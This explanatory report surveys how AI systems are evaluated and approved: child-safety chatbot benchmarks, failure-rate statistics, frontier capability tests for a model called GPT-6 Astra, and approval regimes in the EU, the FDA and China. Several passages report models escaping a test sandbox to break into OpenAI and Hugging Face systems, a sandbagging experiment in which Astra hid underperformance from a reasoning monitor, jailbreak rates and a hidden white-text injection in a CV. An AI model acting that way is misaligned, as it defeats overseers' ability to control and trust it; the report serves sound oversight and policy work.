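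*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found much better results. It tested 125 configurations of 33 models in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. Scores ranged from 22 to 93 for exploring the risk, which means asking the questions needed to judge the danger.

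Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers added up the results. Vowels and colleagues average many items, including supportive conversation and cultural competence, on which almost every model does well. Mock and colleagues count a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot fails it in any of the copied conversations. A chatbot that handled a scenario well three times and badly once would look good under an average but bad under their rule. The stricter count is probably more informative for parents, because a teenager who is refused will often try again, but the average may be fairer for comparing two models. Buyers need to know which method produced a score such as "95 out of 100".

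Model graders make tests on this scale possible, since no team of clinicians could read 32,555 conversations. They seem to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In K-Bench, the grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89 percent. Clinicians agreed only 66 percent of the time on how serious a suicide risk was, so there may be no firm right answer for a grader to match. Overall agreement can also overstate how well a grader judges replies. In SAFE-Teen, the grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 judgements could be compared on the quality of the replies, and agreement on those was moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

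The simulated users are a weaker part of these tests. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated users wrote much like real people, but they could compare only conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded users in danger. Nobody has shown that a model imitates a suicidal person accurately. Young children are also hard to imitate. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), human reviewers judged 70 percent of a simulated child's questions to be clearly child-like.

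Both benchmarks also tested models through the connections that software developers use, without the age checks, filters and parental controls of a finished product. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from the child-safety project KORA, describes a test of 11 finished apps. A simulated child held 1,144 conversations with them, of which 47 percent failed. Seven of the apps coached the child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. KORA also inspected the apps' settings, filters and privacy policies, which made the apps look safer than the conversations did and did not reveal the worst problems.

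Human testers can follow up on something odd that the rubric doesn't cover. The Youth AI Safety Institute uses child development specialists to test products. Some of the money for this comes from companies whose products it evaluates, though the institute says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

Neither benchmark has a pass mark, and lawmakers have not set one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses a bill that, as amended in June 2026, would require companies to take measures to prevent companion chatbots from encouraging a child to self-harm or claiming to be human. "Prevent" suggests a failure rate of zero, which no test can demonstrate. The analysis also describes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general asked developers to test models for harmful flattery and delusional replies before offering them to the public.

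### What a clean result allows

If testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no failures, the true failure rate might be zero, or just low enough that none happened to occur. A short calculation called the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

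(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 conversations, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. A chatbot that failed at that rate would fail 1,000 times in a million conversations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without a death or complication.

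The true failure rate may be far below this upper limit, but the test can't show that. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need three million conversations without a failure, and a single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. Existing tests are much smaller. K-Bench puts each configuration through 200 conversations, so even a result with no failures could not rule out a failure rate of 1.5 percent. *SAFE-Teen* is large overall, but it has only about 900 conversations for each chatbot with each type of prompt. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) includes 20,000 real conversations, and a test of that size with no failures would still allow a rate of 150 failures in a million.

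The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Hundreds of variations on 106 scenarios are not independent, because a chatbot that handles one version of a scenario well will probably handle the others well too. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If teenagers raise a subject that none of the scenarios include, the result sets no upper limit on the failure rate for that subject.

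Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on dangerous conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves self-harm, and the failures that matter happen only in those. If testers hold 3,000 realistic conversations about self-harm and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent of such conversations, or one in a million conversations overall. OpenAI builds its safety tests from difficult cases for a similar reason. But when a chatbot does fail, its score on these tests is not its failure rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns about its tests for users under 18. To calculate that rate from the score, testers would need to know how often such conversations occur, and usually only the company has that information.

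## How frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities

People who test a frontier model need to know how much harm it could do when it works well, as well as whether it works properly for those who depend on it, as they would with a hiring tool or a health chatbot. A model that can find the mistake in a failed virus experiment could help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon, so a high score on tests for such abilities means more potential for harm.

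Careless users can cause harm as well as malicious ones, for example by giving an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, access to a company's files without limiting what it can delete. The model can also do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

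Testers look for the most that a model can do. They may use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and give it software tools and plenty of time. A model that fails to build a cyberattack in a test might still succeed later if someone else finds a better way to use it.

### From threshold to release

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add protections. Developers set these thresholds in published safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human help.

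After defining a threshold, the developer tests whether the model reaches it. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tries to break them and then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI says it won't release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches its Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a major release until its concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

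### Testing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, describes four tests that used questions about laboratory work. OpenAI used these questions because nobody can safely test whether novices could make a biological weapon with Astra's help. It reasoned that a lack of hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. For three of the tests, the threshold was roughly the score that only one expert in five beats. For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it was the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

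| Biology test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. This gives a cautious upper estimate, which put Astra over the threshold for tacit knowledge. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treated the model as High. But these thresholds are only rough guides, and the one for unpublished procedures comes from the results of just 12 scientists.

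OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level, in which Astra had to make predictions such as how a change to a protein would affect its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. OpenAI says most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test that used 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that its training data had included some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and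 used that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and watched without helping. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results from its tests. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges of the hardest type involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, which brought stricter requirements, although it could have cited that finding to argue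 for a lower classification.

### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous replies. The company also reserves some advanced cybersecurity functions for vetted users. Anthropic likewise released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the version for general use has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

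OpenAI tested the first layer with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those about cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The other layers are meant to stop attacks that get past the first.

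Four private companies tried to break the combined safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with cyberattacks, and the company added protections against those methods.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether a protected version of Astra could tell dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. The model refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in six still got some kind of answer. It answered 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent, so more researchers with legitimate questions were turned away. OpenAI argues that a single bad answer is less of a worry because a would-be attacker would need tailored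 help at many steps. That argument is plausible for a novice but weaker for someone who is missing only one piece of information.

The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation using an internal report on these safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the protections were sufficient. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen them, so the framework had some effect. The capability tests had numerical thresholds, but OpenAI published no figure for how much remaining risk would have been too much.

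### How much a system card can prove

A developer writes its own system card and chooses what to include. The Astra card is more credible because it includes results that OpenAI would probably have preferred not to report, such as the finding that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also names outside testers, who could object if OpenAI misreported their findings. But the public can't read the full internal report on the safeguards, because OpenAI withholds details that might help attackers.

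A low score can also be misleading because a model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it from a program that read its written reasoning. The program caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbagged on the real tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so in secret. A low score on a dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it was for earlier models.

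### Reviews before staff use

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before staff can use a model, the company tests its alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend and respects limits. It then monitors the model closely once staff start using it. For public release, it adds protections against misuse.

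Astra went through an early version of this process. OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, limited its use at first, and paused any work with it that did not meet the new safety rules.

Staff use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees tried it, although it had been through the company's usual tests. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Trying the model on staff first helped protect later users, but it put the company's own systems at some risk.

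In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that these reviews should extend to training, with developers required to document their safety measures before continuing certain frontier training runs. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

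### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a detailed way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Code and California's law. According to this document, OpenAI's separate, internal Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal computation thresholds.

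A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead and what would make it reconsider. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which officials can use to check whether the company has interpreted its scores correctly.

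The Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. One of the two exceptions is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. OpenAI used similar reasoning under its own framework when it skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High biology tests.

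The developer may also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then treat the lack of testing as added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can do this work, so a shortage of evaluators could otherwise block a release. But the developer decides how much weight to give that uncertainty, and it has an interest in releasing the product.

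### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026, its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

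CAISI can examine models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST sets no minimum time for a test and does not promise to publish the results. Its announcement gives CAISI no power to stop a release and describes companies' improvements as voluntary.

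The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to models before release. It ran four sets of tests on whether OpenAI's Astra could avoid monitoring. In one, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitors, but did not test whether it evaded them. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI released the model despite the findings and published a summary of them, including these limitations, in its system card.

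Voluntary testing may make a company more willing to hand over a model without safeguards, because the agency testing it cannot punish the company for the results. But if the agency finds a serious danger, it has to persuade the company to act, and the company can release the model before the tests are finished.

Giving the agency more power would create new problems. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) supports narrow, fast testing but warns that it could turn into a licensing system unless the law sets limits, deadlines and a right of appeal. The article quotes IBM's chief executive, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Carvao wants Congress to decide which models and risks the tests cover and to require some public reporting.

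### Developers set their own thresholds

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results, and can change any of these when a model nears a threshold. Developers have substantially changed their thresholds and tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI also retired several tests around the time of Astra's release.

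Developers reply that they have to revise a test once every new model gets nearly full marks on it, because it can no longer show which model is more dangerous. Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI dropped one in which the model had to pick out working proteins, partly because a label in the test's software revealed how many there were. The company says it had begun replacing its Critical biology tests before it started testing Astra, and it published the results of the two it was retiring. Astra scored far below the thresholds on both, so the change did not affect its classification.

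That is a good answer for those two tests, but only because OpenAI published the old results alongside the new ones. Developers could always do this, and could announce any change to a threshold before they know how the next model scores. Neither step would stop a developer from starting with a lenient threshold.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an OpenAI pilot in which four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors with this much access can find errors that someone reading a system card could not. But OpenAI invited them, and its leaders still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI also wants governments to adopt common rules for frontier developers and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

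OpenAI's nonprofit parent is supposed to be a further check on those leaders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it promised and may lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

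## Approval before sale in Europe, in medicine and in China

Developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Companies that sell hiring software in the EU, medical devices in the United States or public chatbots in China must complete a legal procedure first. The procedures differ most in who decides. Providers of hiring software approve their own products, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on medical AI and China's internet regulator decides on chatbots.

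### Preparing a CV screener for the EU market

From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to hiring software. A company that has built a tool to score job applicants, for example, will have to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

The company starts with risk management by listing the ways the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might give women lower scores because of career breaks, or recruiters might reject everyone who scores below 50 without reading their CVs. The company must reduce these risks, test the tool against thresholds it set beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must keep doing this for as long as the tool is in use. The AI Act doesn't specify how large a gap between men and women would be acceptable.

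The training and test data must be relevant, as free of errors as possible, and representative enough of the people who will apply for jobs through the tool. The company must also look for biases in the data and correct them. To find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally protects. The AI Act makes an exception for this purpose, but only if nothing else would work, including artificial data. The company can't share the information, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the planned storage period ends, whichever comes first. A company that updates its tool every week may therefore have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has come back.

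The company then writes the technical documentation, which explains how the tool works, how the company built and tested it, and what its limits are. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form that the European Commission must provide. The tool must also log events automatically so that investigators can trace what happened.

Human oversight depends partly on the tool's design. Recruiters must be able to understand a score, override it and stop using the tool. They also need to know that people tend to trust automatic recommendations too much. A screen that hides everyone outside the top 20 would make it difficult for recruiters to find and correct cases where the tool ranked a candidate too low.

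The AI Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust CV screener would give an applicant the same score whether the CV arrived as a PDF or a Word file. A secure one would ignore an instruction to give the applicant full marks, hidden in white text that recruiters can't see. The company has a lot of room to choose how to measure a CV screener's accuracy, and it states the result in the instructions for employers.

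Finally, the company needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, with named people responsible for them. Small companies can use simpler procedures.

### The provider approves its own tool

Annex VI of the AI Act describes the self-assessment, which the company carries out without any outsider taking part. The company checks that its quality management system meets the law, that its technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that it designed the tool and plans to monitor it as the documentation describes.

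If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and becomes legally responsible for that claim. It then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. For software, the marking can be digital. Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act defines the marking as the provider's own indication that the system conforms, though a customer could easily mistake it for an official seal. An identification number beside the letters shows that a notified body took part, so a CV screener's marking normally won't have one.

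The last step is registration in a public EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant who knew which tool the employer had used could therefore look up its stated accuracy. The test records would stay with the company, which would have to show them to the authorities on request.

Providers can assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of listed high-risk uses. The exception is biometrics, which includes systems that recognise faces or infer emotions. A provider of these systems may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications written by the Commission, for all the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body under Annex VII.

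A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If all other checks prove insufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, and it carries out regular audits after granting one. For listed uses, a certificate lasts at most four years.

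The European Union made the AI Act's requirements part of the procedure for medical AI and other products that already need an outside check, so the notified body that examines the product also examines its AI.

### Standards and assessors in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to spell out what words such as "appropriate" and "representative" require. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if a company follows one, its product is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, and only those. An authority that doubts the product then has to show why it doesn't comply.

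The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these documents. The Commission checks whether each one accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The first standard to reach that stage covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the presumption took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), were still drafts out for comment.

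The original timetable left companies almost no time to prepare. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that a revised request gave the standards bodies until August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were then due to start. To speed things up, the bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier round of comments went well. They would deal with those comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). That saves months, but companies may have to follow a first version with flaws reviewers have already pointed out.

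Missing standards also create work for notified bodies. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't written substitutes, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment. Some older product safety laws let manufacturers that follow standards assess their own products. The European Union now allows this only if they have also applied standards or substitute specifications covering all the AI requirements.

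The EU has tried to make better use of its existing assessors. Notified bodies that already examine devices, lifts or toys can check the AI inside them if authorities have verified the bodies' independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to those products. One application can cover several product laws. Biometric systems have no older product law, so their assessors need a new designation. The rules apply to biometric systems eight months earlier than to the other products.

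### How medical AI gets onto the US market

The FDA offers three main routes to authorisation, and a company's choice depends on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 authorised AI devices on the agency's public list, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

| Route | What the company must show | AI devices | Share |
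|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk is safe and effective | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 21 | 1.3% |

The count comes from the list's update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA adds a device to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* only after publishing a summary of its decision, so the count may be slightly low. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology.

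For 510(k) clearance, the maker of the heart-scan reader would choose an existing product, called the predicate, with the same intended use. The new software may use different technology, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the software is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The company could test its software on stored scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. If the FDA agrees that the products are equivalent, it clears the new one for sale.

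This approach saves companies from proving the same thing repeatedly, and it gives the FDA a concrete basis for comparison. The weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

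Standards can also slip from one product to the next. Suppose the first product finds 90 percent of narrowed arteries, and the FDA treats a new product as equivalent if its detection rate is at most two percentage points lower. If each product used the previous one as its predicate and was two points worse, the fifth successor would find only 80 percent. The principle of equivalence doesn't prevent this, but reviewers can, by asking for a comparison with the original or by setting a minimum. Newer software is also often better than what it replaces.

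If a device has low or moderate risk but no suitable predicate, the company can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, through this route in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and sets conditions for later products in it. Those products can use 510(k) clearance, with the first one as their predicate.

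Generative AI fits this system badly because it can produce so many different outputs. Mesko reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses it. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to evaluate such devices before sale.

### Getting permission for future updates

A company normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If its software improves with more data, the company must either apply repeatedly or leave patients with an older version. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

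In the plan, which is part of the original application, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their possible effects. The heart-scan company might plan to retrain its software for a new type of scanner. It could promise to test each retrained version on 500 new patients and release it only if sensitivity was at least 90 percent and specificity at least 95 percent. The company could then release any version that passed without asking the FDA again. The plan would not cover a version that failed, or one that also looked for tumours.

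The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but a plan for a hiring tool would not need outside approval. By contrast, an FDA reviewer can reject a plan that says only that the company will make improvements.

Even under a detailed plan, if the company tests dozens of versions on the same 500 patients, one may pass by luck. The plan should therefore require new test patients or limit the number of attempts.

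### How much clinical evidence there is

Most tests of medical AI use scans that hospitals already have on file. In a prospective study, researchers decide on their methods first and then collect data from new patients. This is a harder test because the researchers can't choose convenient scans afterwards. If doctors use the software during the study, the study can also show whether they act on the software's results and whether patients do better.

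*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people. Few companies seem to do any. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of 1,357 AI devices on the market by December 2025 and linked only 34, or 2.5 percent, to registered trials. They classed four of those trials as retrospective, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.2 percent. Only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

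That search probably missed some studies because it relied on links in the FDA's public summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a higher share by examining the content of the summaries for 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. Of these, 53 (7.7 percent) had at least some prospective data, and six had a randomised trial. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a formal clinical trial was reported for 8.6 percent of the devices, while 22.8 percent had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. The public record therefore shows prospective evidence for roughly 2 to 9 percent of devices, depending on the method and the field.

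The tests are also often small. Fewer than half of the 691 summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. If one in ten of 300 patients had a narrowed artery, only 30 would have the condition. Software that found 27 of them would have an observed sensitivity of 90 percent, with a confidence interval of about 74 to 97 percent. Only 4.5 percent of the summaries described the patients' demographics, so a hospital usually can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own.

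These figures don't show that most medical AI is unsafe. Software that outlines an organ or measures a blood vessel may not need a trial with patient outcomes, since a radiologist can see whether the outline is right. The FDA may also have better evidence than it publishes. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency leaves most of each application out of its public information. But tests on stored scans are weak evidence for software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, because the benefit depends on what happens after the software flags a patient.

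Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for much of the shortage of evidence that these devices benefit patients. Investors reward a start-up for getting clearance, and insurers may then pay for the device without such evidence. A trial would cost the company money and might produce a bad result. Regulators or insurers will probably have to require the evidence if they want it.

### China's filing system

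China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its public service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". These terms roughly mean that the service could influence what people think or encourage them to act together, as most general chatbots could. The approach comes from earlier internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, traces similar duties to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms.

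In China, "filing" works more like getting a licence than notifying the authorities. The provider tests its model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can question the results or demand changes. The service may open to the public only after the national office completes the filing.

A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model, such as a travel assistant on a filed chatbot, registers it with the local office and doesn't need a national filing of its own. The app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page.

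By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). This means 497 services completed national filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The pace varied widely, with 48 filings in January and February and 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

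### The Chinese test questions

China's current national standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has translated it in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Testers anywhere would recognise several of the risks, such as discrimination, privacy violations and bad medical information. The first group is political and covers content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. To pass, a chatbot must therefore avoid certain harms to users and stay within the limits of Chinese censorship.

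To prepare for the assessment, testers build three banks of questions and draw random samples from them.

| What the questions test | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

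The last test checks whether a chatbot refuses too many questions. The test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health. A general chatbot can't avoid politics, because it has to answer these questions acceptably.

The standard also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers then check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

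Numerical pass marks have an advantage over the EU's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, because a provider knows what it has to achieve. But the 90 percent mark is easier to meet than it looks. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of the less sensitive risks, including privacy. If a bank of 2,000 had 20 questions on privacy, a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about one percentage point. A model that gave acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would pass a random sample of 1,000 questions by chance about one time in six. Testers who write their own questions can also make them easy.

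The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw answers. Providers must also screen what users type, with keyword lists or other software, so users should see fewer bad answers than the model gives in the test. The standard describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and question banks updated monthly. After an important update to the model, the provider must repeat its own safety assessment.

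It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these rules. According to a note in CSET's translation, the tougher measures may be difficult to enforce because competition in China is fierce and new models appear rapidly. Several companies whose products the standard covers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

### Independence, speed, cost and openness

| | EU: CV screener | US: 510(k) for medical AI | China: public chatbot |
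|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Internal documents and tests | A comparison with an existing device | A security assessment |
| Who decides | The provider | The FDA | The internet regulator |
| What comes out | A declaration and CE marking | Clearance to sell | A filing number |
| Wait for a decision | None | FDA target of 90 days, excluding time the company takes to reply | Not stated in the regulator's notices |
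| What the public can read | Instructions and declaration | A summary of the decision | The service's name and filing number |

The FDA is the most independent of the three in the sense that matters to patients, because it has no product to sell and a company can't choose a different agency. Companies pay fees to both the FDA and Europe's notified bodies, but in Europe they can choose which body to hire. China's regulator is also independent of the provider, but it protects the government's interests too, and these may conflict with those of a user who wants an honest answer about politics.

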